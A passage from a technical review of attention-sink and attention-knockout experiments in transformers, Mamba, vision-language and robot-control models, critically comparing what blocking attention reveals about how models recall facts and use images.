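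If heads use sinks to switch off, giving them another way to do so should make those sinks unnecessary. Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with gates that can scale down a head's output directly. With the gates, empty sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but sinks with ordinary values rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. The evidence for the fall is weak because they trained each version only once and, under a stricter counting rule, found at most 0.02 empty sinks per image even without gates. The rise appeared under both counting rules, so adding gates does not by itself stop attention from concentrating on one token.

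### Masking sinks in image generators

In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) tested whether the dependence on sinks reported in StreamingLLM extends to Stable Diffusion 3, a model that turns noise into an image over many steps. Its attention layers process the image and the words of the prompt together, without a causal mask. The most attended token was almost never the first one in the sequence, and in over 99.9% of the cases they recorded it was a text token. They did not determine whether these text tokens were meaningful words or padding.

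At each step, and separately in each head, Wu and Summa averaged the attention that each token received from all positions. They then subtracted 10,000 from the scores of the token or tokens with the highest averages before the softmax, which in practice reduces their weights to zero and rescales the rest. They generated images for 553 prompts with and without this masking, using the same random seeds.

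| Masked tokens | Change in match with the prompt | Change in predicted human preference | Visual distance from the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top token, layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 | 0.19 |
| Top token, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 | 0.24 |
| Top five tokens, layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 | 0.31 |

Automatic models produced all three measures: CLIP-T for the match with the prompt, HPS-v2 for preference and LPIPS for visual distance. Only the two score changes in the last row were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. Another table in the paper gives two of the changes in prompt match with the opposite sign, but both are also within the 0.002 that Wu and Summa treat as negligible. Masking the top token in the middle block of a second image generator, SDXL, also left the match with the prompt almost unchanged.

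The images themselves did change. In a separate test with 64 prompts, Wu and Summa masked the same tokens in every head of layer 12. Masking the most attended token moved the image 0.35 from the original, compared with 0.05 for a random token. With five tokens masked, the distances were 0.44 and 0.10. The most attended tokens therefore strongly influenced which image the model produced but had little effect on whether it suited the prompt. Many different images can suit a prompt equally well, so these scores miss large changes in the image, much as a count of decision flips misses large changes in a classifier's output.

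Wu and Summa's figures suggest that masking sinks shifted the overall set of images more than changing the scheduler, the procedure that sets the denoising steps. On one measure, masking sinks gave 432 to 996, a different scheduler gave 331, and a new random seed gave 115. Wu and Summa nevertheless describe the shift from masking as similar to that from an aggressive change of scheduler.

Masking the ten most attended tokens also lowered the preference score by 0.005 more than masking ten random tokens did. With fifty tokens, the difference was 0.020. The match with the prompt still did not clearly change.

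This was a much weaker intervention than StreamingLLM's. Of the three layers tested, layer 12 had the most concentrated attention, and its top token received 9.5% of the attention on average, compared with 71% for the first token in Llama-3.1-8B. The masks also covered at most three layers, so the model could still use the same text tokens in the other layers, whereas dropping a token from a language model's cache removes it from every layer. The results show that these image generators can do without their most attended tokens in a few layers, but they don't show that image generators in general depend less on sinks than language models do.

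### A learned vector that attracts 20 to 60% of attention

Tarasov and colleagues studied a high-attention token they made themselves. In a technique called cramming, researchers keep a language model fixed and adjust a single input vector until the model can reproduce a text from it. The progressive version starts with one token of the text and adds the next whenever the model correctly predicts every token so far. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could encode 1,438 tokens on average.

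The finished vector attracted 20 to 60% of attention in some layers. It also interfered with the model's other abilities. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on HellaSwag, where the model has to choose the most plausible of four continuations. When they kept the original context and placed a crammed vector before it, accuracy fell from 61.9% to about 40%. On a general-knowledge test, a vector that encoded the worked examples lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 48.1%, while a random vector lowered it only to 62.7%. The harm therefore came from what the optimisation had put into the vector, and not just from adding an unfamiliar token.

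An obvious possible cause is that the vector takes attention away from the real text. To test this, Tarasov and colleagues masked the attention scores to the vector in some of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They measured HellaSwag accuracy and how well the model could still reproduce the crammed text when given the correct preceding tokens.

The first experiment masked one layer at a time. Masking in the earliest layers sharply reduced the model's ability to reproduce the text, but HellaSwag accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The vector received the most attention in late layers, and masking any one of those layers had little effect on either measure.

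Masking one layer can miss an effect if other layers have the same function, so they also masked layers cumulatively. When they masked from the first layer upwards, HellaSwag accuracy returned to its normal level after only the first several layers, while the ability to reproduce the text steadily disappeared. When they masked from the last layer downwards, accuracy stayed near the reduced level through most of the network and recovered only when the mask reached the early layers. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B showed the same pattern.

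The second series matters most because it removed the vector from all the high-attention late layers together and still didn't undo the harm. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the concentrated attention is a symptom of the damage, not its cause. A plausible explanation is that other positions had already taken in the vector's influence in the early layers, so removing it later made no difference. The result is strong evidence that a token need not have its effect in the layer that attends to it most. It is weaker evidence about ordinary sinks because, unlike ordinary tokens, the vector was optimised to make a model recite a text.

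### Discarding tokens that receive little attention

Engineers use attention weights to decide which tokens to drop from a full cache. *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds up the attention each token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals, called heavy hitters, along with the most recent ones. The paper also reports that removing the heavy hitters significantly reduced performance.

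At first sight this confirms that highly attended tokens matter. But a total also depends on how many positions have had the chance to attend to a token. Suppose that a text has five tokens and each position spreads its attention evenly over everything it can read. The first token's total is

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5} = 2.28$$

and the last token's is 0.2, although no head prefers either. A sink at the start of the text adds a real preference to this advantage, so it will usually be among the heavy hitters. Removing them then probably removes the sink as well, which was enough on its own to ruin Llama-2-13B's predictions. To find out whether the highly attended words matter for their content, one would have to keep the sink and remove the other heavy hitters.

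The success of cache eviction supports a more limited claim, that tokens with little attention are often dispensable. The earlier formula for renormalised removal explains why low attention is better evidence that a token can be removed than high attention is that it must be kept. Removing a token with a very small weight changes a head's output little, unless the token's value vector is exceptionally far from the rest, a case that Goel and colleagues' method takes into account. But removing a token with a large weight doesn't always change the output much, because the other tokens may supply the same content.

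Even this applies only to queries that have already run. Suppose a contract states a deposit amount on its first page, and nothing refers to it again until a user asks about it at the end. The amount may have received little attention until then, so a method that ranks tokens by past attention could have discarded it. StreamingLLM has a similar weakness because it drops everything between the opening tokens and the recent ones. Its perplexity can still stay low, since most words are predictable from nearby text.

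### Raising attention to function words

If attention shows where a model gets useful information, directing more of it to useful tokens might improve predictions. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried directing more attention to function words (articles, prepositions and, by their definition, punctuation). They had proposed that these tokens pass context along a sentence from one to the next.

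Results from OPT-1.3B gave some reason to expect a benefit. At 16 of 21 distances, replacing nearby prepositions with line breaks hurt the model's prediction of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words did. But GPT-2 showed this at only 7 of 20 distances and Llama-3.2-1B at none. These results are also unstable, since identical runs gave average effects that differed by up to a factor of two. The line breaks themselves may also affect predictions.

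To raise the attention, Dangal and Shakya added a constant $\delta$ to the score of every function token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. If function tokens together hold a share $P$ of a head's attention, and the other scores stay the same, each of their weights becomes

$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha\, e^{\delta}}{1 + P(e^{\delta} - 1)}$$

At the largest setting, $\delta = 2$, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. The formula would double each weight if function tokens started with 40% of the attention, but would raise it by only 21% if they started with 80%. The measured increases are modest for such a large constant and are similar to what the formula gives for heads that already attend mostly to function tokens.

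The extra attention brought no consistent benefit:

| Model | Parameters | Random seeds | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 10 | None |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 2 | None |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | 5 | Mixed, about zero overall |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | 2 | Some harm (preliminary) |

These models are small by current standards, and two seeds are too few to show either harm or no effect. Dangal and Shakya also checked the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, but some of the null results are at distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

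In another experiment, Dangal and Shakya measured attention without changing it. Average attention was 79 to 90% lower at a distance of 50 tokens than at five, depending on the model. But models in which attention fell more slowly with distance were not consistently better at retrieving facts from earlier in the text. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's behaviour without determining it, and that function words contribute through the information in their vectors. They say this casts doubt on using attention scores to decide what to evict from the cache.

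The experiments give only limited support for that last point, because raising attention to a token is not the reverse of removing attention from it. Training has adjusted a model's weights to predict well, so extra attention could easily do nothing or do harm even where the existing attention is essential. Dangal and Shakya's results are evidence against the idea that more attention to function words improves predictions, but they don't show what would happen if those words received none.

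## Blocking attention between positions to trace factual recall

The tests so far remove the largest attention weights. Researchers who study how language models recall facts instead choose which edges to test by the role of the words they connect. To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine the company's name with the relation, ownership, and have the result available at "by", the position from which it predicts the next word. Only attention moves information between positions, so some edges into "by" must carry information required for the answer, whatever their weights. The researchers test which edges the model needs to produce the answer, and in which layers.

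### The knockout procedure

Geva and colleagues designed attention knockout to trace factual recall. They divide a query into the subject ("Beats Music"), the last position ("by") and everything else ("is owned"), and treat the words outside the subject as expressing the relation. We assume below that each word is one token.

They first run the model normally and record the probability of its answer. They then choose a group of positions, such as the subject, and a window of neighbouring layers. In each layer $\ell$ of the window, they set

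$$M^{\ell,h}_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for every head } h$$

where $i$ is the last position, $j$ is each position in the chosen group, and $M$ is the mask that the model adds to its attention scores before the softmax. With a nine-layer window, this blocks the edges from "by" to "Beats" and from "by" to "Music" in every head of nine layers.

They then rerun the model with these edges blocked and report the relative change in the answer's probability. They repeat this with the window centred on each layer in turn, which gives a curve of the effect against depth.

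The experiments blocked attention across windows of nine layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 model and five layers in the 28-layer GPT-J, just under a fifth of each network. A window is necessary because two positions have a separate edge in every layer, so information blocked in one layer could cross in the next. Information could also cross in layers below the window. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that an edge is still critical if blocking it does damage despite such leakage. That argument is sound for positive results, but when blocking an edge has no effect, the information may already have crossed in an earlier layer.

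Blocking attention between two positions in every head shows that necessary information passes between them, but not which head carries it. Researchers who study circuits therefore block edges in single heads. Others have applied the all-heads version to images and video.

The queries came from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. Geva and colleagues kept 1,209 queries that GPT-2 answered correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J answered correctly, so the results apply only to how these models produce correct answers. They looked only at the first token of each answer, which might be "Wash" for "Washington".

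### Relation first, subject later

In the middle-upper layers, blocking attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other positions lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Both models showed this order, so information about the relation seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

Geva and colleagues used gradients to measure how sensitive the answer to the Beats Music sentence was to each position at each layer. "Owned" mattered only in the first few layers, while the subject stayed relevant until deep in the network. This fits the order that the knockout results suggest, although the paper reports no knockout result for this sentence.

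They also blocked the last position's attention to every subject token except one. The model usually still predicted the answer if the remaining token was the final one ("Music" in the example). If that token was blocked, the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100%. This makes sense because, under a causal mask, the final subject token is the only one in the name that can attend to the whole name, so the vector at "Music" has to represent the company.

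Word order made little difference to the subject's peak. When the relation came before the subject, however, blocking the relation did more damage, and over more layers. Geva and colleagues attribute this to the first position, because blocking attention to it tends to hurt GPT-like models whatever token is there. StreamingLLM exposed the same dependence on the opening token.

To check how much blocking the first position mattered, they repeated the experiment and left that position readable. The largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the drop from blocking the non-subject positions shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Both peaks remained and still support the same order of events, but a good part of the 60% seems to come from losing an attention sink and to have little to do with missing facts. The 40% may be slightly too low, though,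 because when a sentence opens with a one-token subject, leaving the first position readable leaves the whole subject readable.

Geva and colleagues also tried windows of 1 to 21 layers. They found the same two peaks, with larger drops for longer windows, except that blocking the relation in GPT-2 changed almost nothing when the window was one layer. They suggest that several layers process the relation, so no single layer is essential. A percentage drop from a knockout experiment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the window length.

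A percentage change is also hard to interpret without its formula. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) uses five-layer windows to block whole regions of a prompt, but divides the change in log-probability by the original log-probability. Suppose blocking halves the probability of a one-token answer. Under Geva and colleagues' formula, the change is −50% whatever the original probability. Under the log-probability formula, it is −311% if the probability began at 0.8 and −18% if it began at 0.02. The study warns that a more confident model will show a larger effect for the same absolute change, and that the effect also depends on the region and layers chosen. It does not use these results as primary evidence.

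### What knockout contributes to the three-step account

Knockout can show that something the answer needs passes from "Music" to "by" in the upper layers, but not what it is. It might be the answer itself, or only the identity of the company. Geva and colleagues used other methods to find out. In their three-step account, early layers gather facts about the subject at its final token, the relation then reaches the last position, and the last position uses the relation to extract the right fact from the subject's vector.

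The evidence that the relation arrives before the subject comes mainly from knockout, but the evidence that the model gathers facts about the subject comes from a different method. Geva and colleagues took the vector at the final subject token and applied the projection that the model normally uses to turn its last layer into word predictions. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". They also counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's input embeddings in GPT-2.

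To find the source of these facts, they zeroed the updates at the final subject token in ten consecutive layers. Zeroing the early feed-forward updates lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. Unlike blocking edges, this intervention removes what a component adds at one position and leaves the links between positions intact.

To study the extraction step, they projected each attention layer's update at the last position and checked whether its top token was the model's final answer. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2's queries and 76.7% of GPT-J's. When they blocked attention to the subject, the figures fell to 30.2% and 27.8%. When the last position could attend only to the first position, they fell to zero, which is expected if the model depends on the first token but doesn't get the answer from it.

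The attention layers also do more than copy the top-ranked token from the subject vector. When that vector was projected onto the vocabulary before extraction, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average.

This is good evidence for a typical route, but it doesn't show that the route is the only one. Nearly a third of GPT-2's queries showed no extraction by attention, and a feed-forward update had the answer as its top token in 31.3% of queries. Much of the account also depends on projecting intermediate vectors onto the vocabulary, which Geva and colleagues call an approximation, especially in early layers.

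In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) later questioned the first step for some models. They examined 17 models, using 100 correctly answered sentences for each. In the GPT and Llama models they highlight, early feed-forward layers contributed most at the final subject token. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers contributed more.

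Choe and colleagues found that restoring the early attention outputs in a run with a corrupted subject helped the Qwen-based models a lot, but putting the corrupted outputs back hardly hurt them. They decided that the second test had failed to suppress attention, so they zeroed attention's updates directly, and the result supported the first test. But this can't show that attention stores the facts, because zeroing the updates also blocks the flow of information from "Beats" to "Music", and without the full name there may be no fact to look up.

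The timing of the relation may also vary. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), a study of factual recall in several languages, marked the relation words by hand instead of treating every word outside the subject as the relation. Blocking the relation and blocking the subject both caused large drops in layers 10 to 20, in English and other languages. This timing could be due to a different model, or marking the words by hand could have removed some of the early effect that comes from filler words and the first position.

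Researchers have also used knockout to study what happens after information reaches the last position. For questions with several correct answers, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) blocks that position's attention to chosen tokens and compares the feed-forward outputs with and without the block. The comparison is meant to distinguish between using the subject to recall answers and using earlier answers to avoid repeating them, which a drop in one answer's probability would not do.

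### Blocking links in models without attention weights

If knockout traces where information has to travel, it should also work in models that move information by other means. Mamba models are state-space models, which read a text from left to right and carry a running state from each position to the next. In simplified form,

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i u_i, \qquad y_i = C_i h_i$$

where $u_i$ is the input at position $i$, $h_i$ is the state, $y_i$ is the output, and $A_i$ controls how much of the old state survives. There are no attention weights here. But substituting the first equation into itself repeatedly gives

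$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} M_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad M_{ij} = C_i\, A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j$$

so every earlier position contributes to the output with its own coefficient, much as it does in attention. (This $M$ is a matrix of coefficients, not a mask.) In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) block the link between two positions by setting $M_{ij}$ to zero. An earlier study of Mamba by Sharma, Atkinson and Bau had cut a token off from all later positions at once, which cannot show where its information needs to go.

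Endy and colleagues compared two generations of Mamba with GPT-2 on 672 CounterFact queries that all the models answered correctly. They blocked the last position's access to each part of the query in windows of nine layers. The table shows how the answer's probability changed.

| Blocked part | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Drop in later-middle layers | Drop in later-middle layers | Drop in later-middle layers |
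| Relation | Drop in early layers, weaker later | Drop, then sharp rise, in late layers | Effect mainly in late layers |
| First token | Clear drop | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Rise to nearly 1 in the last layers | No comparable effect |

The subject result is the most general. It also held for Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon-Mamba (a larger Mamba-1 model), and for different sizes within each family. The relation result does not hold for every model, so recall does not require the order of events that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

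Some of the differences between GPT-2 and Mamba may come from the intervention. Mamba's coefficients have no fixed total, so Endy and colleagues in effect compare renormalised removal in GPT-2 with plain zeroing in Mamba. This should matter most for the first token. Endy and colleagues note earlier evidence that sinks are more pronounced when attention weights are normalised, which would explain why Mamba hardly depends on its first token. But plain zeroing would not reveal an empty sink in Mamba even if there were one.

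When Endy and colleagues stopped the last position in Mamba-1 from using its own input in the last nine layers, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This is the strangest result, and they don't explain it. Falcon-Mamba behaved similarly. Every query in the sample was one the model already answered correctly, so the rise doesn't show that the intervention makes the model more accurate. An intervention that only made the model more certain of its top choice would produce the same result. The rise does show that a change in probability after a knockout doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost information.

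Blocking a window of nine layers did much more damage in the smallest models than in the larger ones. Nine layers are 37.5% of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. With shorter windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones.

Mamba also allows a test with no direct counterpart in transformers. Each feature of the state fades at its own learned rate, so Endy and colleagues compared the slowest-fading third with the fastest-fading third. Blocking only the slow features of the subject had almost the same effect as blocking all of them, while blocking only the fast ones had little effect. This would be expected if the subject's information has to persist across several words before the model uses it, although the researchers describe the evidence as correlational.

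### Does the size of the attention predict the damage?

These experimenters choose edges by the role of the words, so their results don't show whether attention would have pointed to the same edges. Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) compare the two directly in *From RAGs to rich parameters*. They gave Llama-2 (7B) and Phi-2 (2.7B) 1,209 factual queries, with and without a short passage, written by GPT-4, that contained the answer exactly once. One query was "Eavan Boland was born in", with a passage that mentioned Dublin.

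They measured each token's attention contribution at the last position, which is essentially Kobayashi and colleagues' weighted length. Because about 70% of layers contributed almost nothing, they averaged only the largest 5% of contributions. They then blocked the same tokens and recorded how much the probability of the answer fell.

| Measure | Llama-2 | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of subject, no passage | 9.01 | 72.60 |
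| Contribution of subject, with passage | 5.61 | 10.67 |
| Contribution of answer word in passage | 7.12 | 20.89 |
| Drop from blocking subject, no passage | 95% | about 60% |
| Drop from blocking subject, with passage | under 5% | under 5% |
| Drop from blocking answer word in passage | up to 20% | up to 25% |

With a passage, the answer word ranked above the subject on both measures, but the sizes of the contributions didn't match the effects of blocking. In Llama-2, the answer word's contribution was only 1.3 times the subject's, but blocking it lowered the probability by as much as 20%, compared with under 5% for the subject. Adding the passage reduced the subject's contribution by 38% but almost eliminated the effect of blocking it. Without a passage, the subject's contribution was eight times as large in Phi-2 as in Llama-2, but blocking it lowered the probability less.

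Vectors in different models have different scales, which could explain the last mismatch. Within one model, redundancy is the more likely explanation. When the passage contains the answer, the model can answer without the subject's contribution, even though that contribution is still more than half its former size.

The figures for queries without a passage are uncertain. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, gives the drop from blocking the subject as 20% for Llama-2 and 25% for Phi-2, instead of 95% and about 60%. Wadhwa and colleagues report the same 20% and 25% for blocking the answer word when there is a passage, so one paper may have mislabelled them. In both papers, the subject's effect falls below 5% when there is a passage.

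Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that models take a "shortcut" and rely minimally on their stored knowledge when the context supplies an answer. But they had instructed the models to use the context "and not prior knowledge", which weakens this conclusion. They also blocked only the mention of Boland in the query, so the model could still use the passage about her, which contained her name too.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared correct and wrong answers by blocking attention to the subject. They ran 12,293 factual queries on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the blocking moved the output distribution. If it moved the distribution more for a wrong answer than it did on average for correct ones, they labelled the answer an associated error, meaning that the model had drawn it from a real but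 misleading link to the subject. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. Llama-3-8B produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors.

Attention contributions from the subject were large in the middle layers for correct answers and associated errors, and consistently smaller for the other errors. Cheang and colleagues warn that knockout effects differ between the two kinds of error by construction, since they used knockout to sort them. The sorting is still useful for checking whether contributions track knockout effects, and on average the errors with larger effects also had larger contributions. This compares groups, so it doesn't show how well the contribution predicts the effect for a single query.

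Their results also show that attention to the subject is a limited guide to whether an answer is true. They trained a classifier to detect errors from the attention weights between the last position and the subject. It scored 0.92 at telling the other errors in Llama-3-8B from correct answers, but only 0.58 for associated errors, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Strong attention to the subject suggests that the model is using what it has learned about the subject, which may be wrong.

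Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, tested prediction separately for each text. The models summarized a supplied text or answered questions about it, so they mostly used information from the text instead of recalling facts. The researchers masked random halves of the text in all layers and heads, and measured how the probability of the model's response changed. This stops every later position from attending to a masked token, so it is closer to deleting the token than to blocking attention between two positions.

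Attention weights averaged over all heads were an unreliable guide to these changes, and quite a poor one for Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, the model correctly stated that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances the text gave for his field goals, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. The average over heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

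Cohen-Wang and colleagues then learned a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, and scored a token $s$ by

$$\tau_s = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \alpha_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $\alpha_{\ell h}(s)$ is the head's attention to the token, averaged over the response. These scores predicted the effects of masking about as well as methods that run dozens of new maskings for each text. Attention weights can therefore predict what a model needs, provided that one knows which heads to count. Learning that took about 64,000 masked runs per model.

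## Blocking attention between images, text and actions

To answer questions about a picture, a vision-language model turns the picture into tokens and puts them in the same sequence as the words. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a vector for each one, and a small network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The attention layers then process image and text tokens in the same way, so an experimenter can use the knockout procedure used in studies of factual recall to block attention between them, for example from every question token to the image tokens.

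The image usually comes before the question, so under a causal mask question tokens can attend to image tokens but not the reverse. Information from the image then has two main routes to the last position, where the answer begins. That position can attend to the image tokens directly, or to question tokens that already carry information from the image.

### The route from video to answer

In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) traced these routes in models that answer questions about videos. Their main model was LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a 32-layer model trained on still images. They trained it further on video. It receives eight frames of 144 tokens each, and later frames can attend to earlier ones. The multiple-choice questions, such as whether a person is putting on a jacket or taking it off, depend on the order of events. Kim and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly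 and blocked attention in windows of nine layers.

Links between frames mattered in layers 6 to 15, links from the video to the question in layers 6 to 20, and links from the question to the last position in layers 16 to 25. To set these ranges, Kim and colleagues averaged the effects over blocks of five layers and kept the blocks where the answer's probability fell by more than 5%. The order was the same in three other models, but the ranges differed somewhat.

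Blocking attention between frames in the first half of the network lowered accuracy by 18 to 24 points on the three tasks with two options, and by 45 and 61 points on the two tasks with four. Blocking it in the second half lowered accuracy by at most 1.7 points. The model had originally answered every question correctly, so guessing would have lowered accuracy by 50 points with two options and 75 with four. The model therefore still had some useful information without attention between frames, perhaps from single frames. The same intervention had little effect on the original image model in most tasks, which suggests that the dependence on attention between frames came from the video training.

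The last position took most of its information from the tokens of the correct option and little directly from the rest of the question. When Kim and colleagues removed the options and asked the model to complete a sentence instead, the last position also took information directly from the video. The route that information takes therefore depends on the question's format as well as the model.

A knockout shows that a link is needed, but not that the needed links are enough on their own. Kim and colleagues tested this by keeping only the three important kinds of link, each in its own layers, and blocking the last position's direct access to the video in every layer. As a control, they blocked the same number of edges at random. The table gives percent accuracy on TVBench, the benchmark that supplied the questions.

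| Model | Edges kept | All edges | Important links only | Random edges blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B (video) | 42% | 51.5 | 51.2 | 40.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B (video) | 44% | 55.1 | 54.6 | 41.5 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B (video) | 40% | 56.0 | 56.0 | 41.0 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58% | 55.2 | 57.2 | 22.2 |

(For the 13B model, the paper gives 37% of edges kept, but its own counts work out to 44%.)

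The layer ranges came from one TVBench task, so a good result on TVBench alone would be weak evidence. But accuracy also stayed within about one point on the TOMATO benchmark, and the 7B model lost only 0.6 points on longer videos. The selected links are therefore enough for these multiple-choice questions. They may not be enough for open-ended questions, where the last position normally attends directly to the video, a link this test removes.

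### When an answer stops needing the image

A vision-language model writing a long answer can attend to the image at every new word. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) measured how long it needs to do so. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, and blocked attention to the image separately for the question tokens and the answer tokens. The block started either at a chosen layer or after a chosen number of answer tokens. The model kept the vectors it had already computed, including any image information in them.

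When the model gave only a final answer, it needed the image only while processing the question. In a task that involved counting coloured shapes, blocking the question tokens' access to the image from a given layer upwards reduced accuracy if that layer was below about 44. For counting objects in photographs, the threshold was about layer 24. Blocking the answer tokens' access to the image caused no observed loss of accuracy at any layer in either task.

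When Osaka and colleagues asked the model to reason step by step first, the answer tokens did need the image. In the shape-counting task, blocking access to the image after 32 answer tokens still caused about two thirds of the loss from blocking it after the first token. After 64 tokens, the loss was small. In the photograph task, the loss had already faded by token 32. The model showed no such loss when it received the same instruction but had to answer immediately, so the instruction alone did not create the dependence. In the photograph task, step-by-step answers depended on the image for longer than direct answers but were no more accurate.

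The number of tokens matters less than whether the text already contains the facts the question requires. Suppose the model has correctly said that the only yellow star is in the lower left quadrant, and the next question asks how many green objects are there. The earlier answer doesn't mention the colours of the other objects. When the earlier answer listed those colours, blocking the image caused almost no loss. An answer of the same length that listed only the shapes did not prevent the loss.

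Osaka and colleagues then timed the block to the content of each response. Accuracy fell by 16.7 points when they blocked access to the image just before the model wrote the first relevant colour, but did not change overall when they blocked it once the text contained enough colours to determine the count. They also replaced the image's stored keys and values with those of a recoloured image that had a different correct count. This shifted the model's answers towards the new count when done before the model had written the colours, but not after. The earlier loss of accuracy was therefore not merely a general breakdown caused by the mask.

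This doesn't prove that the model stopped depending on the image because it had written the colours. By the later point, it had also done more computation and might already have reached an answer.

Another of their experiments shows how much the image information already in the question tokens can matter. Osaka and colleagues fixed the first 64 tokens of an answer and recomputed the model's internal vectors with and without attention from the question tokens to the image. They then blocked answer tokens from token 65 onwards from attending to the image.

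| Source of the fixed text | Question could read the image | Question could not read the image |
|---|---|---|
| Written with the question's access open | 87% → 81% | 80% → 66% |
| Written with the question's access blocked | 83% → 67% | 69% → 33% |

In both rows, the later block did more damage when the question tokens could not attend to the image. Two runs with the same words can therefore differ in how much they depend on the image. In a second model, InternVL3-14B, whether the question tokens could attend to the image mattered only at the start of the answer, so the pattern may not be general.

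### One layer, several layers or all layers

The number of blocked layers can determine whether a link appears to matter. When Kim and colleagues blocked attention between frames in one layer at a time, the answer's probability barely changed. Blocking it in windows of five, nine or thirteen layers clearly lowered the probability.

Robot-control models give more varied results. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, π0.5 and OpenVLA, on four sets of simulated tasks, with 200 attempts per set. It blocked attention between image and text tokens while the model encoded its input, attention from the action tokens to the text or image tokens, or a combination of these. The table gives success rates in percent with the block in every layer. It lists LIBERO-10, the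 set with the longest tasks, separately and gives a range for the other three.

| Blocked in all layers | π0.5, LIBERO-10 | π0.5, other sets | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.5 | 96.0–99.5 | 58.0 | 74.0–75.5 |
| Image–text links in the input | 0 | 11.5–77.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions reading text | 39.0 | 96.5–99.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions reading images | 0 | 0–4.0 | 1.0 | 16.0–44.0 |
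| Image–text links, and actions reading text | 71.5 | 10.5–70.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Image–text links, and actions reading images | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The action tokens of π0.5 depend almost completely on attending directly to the images. OpenVLA sometimes succeeds when its action tokens can't attend to the images, presumably because its text tokens already contain information from them. But it always fails when the action tokens can't attend to the text.

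Shi and colleagues also blocked these links one layer at a time on LIBERO-10. Cutting π0.5's actions off from the images in the most sensitive layer reduced success to 4%. Cutting them off from the text in any one layer made little difference, but doing so in all layers reduced success from 93.5% to 39%. Testing only single layers would have missed this dependence on text, because the other layers could still supply the text information. In OpenVLA, blocking the text in any one of several layers reduced success to zero.

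One layer can be critical for a robot but hardly matter for questions about video, and this may be partly because the experiments measure success differently. A robot has to choose many movements in a row, and an attempt counts only if the robot completes the task, so small errors at each step can add up to failure. The video experiments measure the change in the probability of one answer, so errors don't accumulate over many steps.

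In these experiments, "text" also covers more than the instruction. For π0.5 it includes a token that marks the start of the text and a newline at the end. Blocking all the text lowered π0.5's score by 13.8 points on average over the four task sets, but Shi and colleagues report that dropping only the instruction tokens lowered it by 1.3. Most of the loss therefore seems to involve the start token or the newline. Blocking the first position similarly inflated some of the effects in factual recall. OpenVLA's text includes a fixed prompt around the instruction, so its total failure without text doesn't prove that its actions depend on the wording of the instruction.

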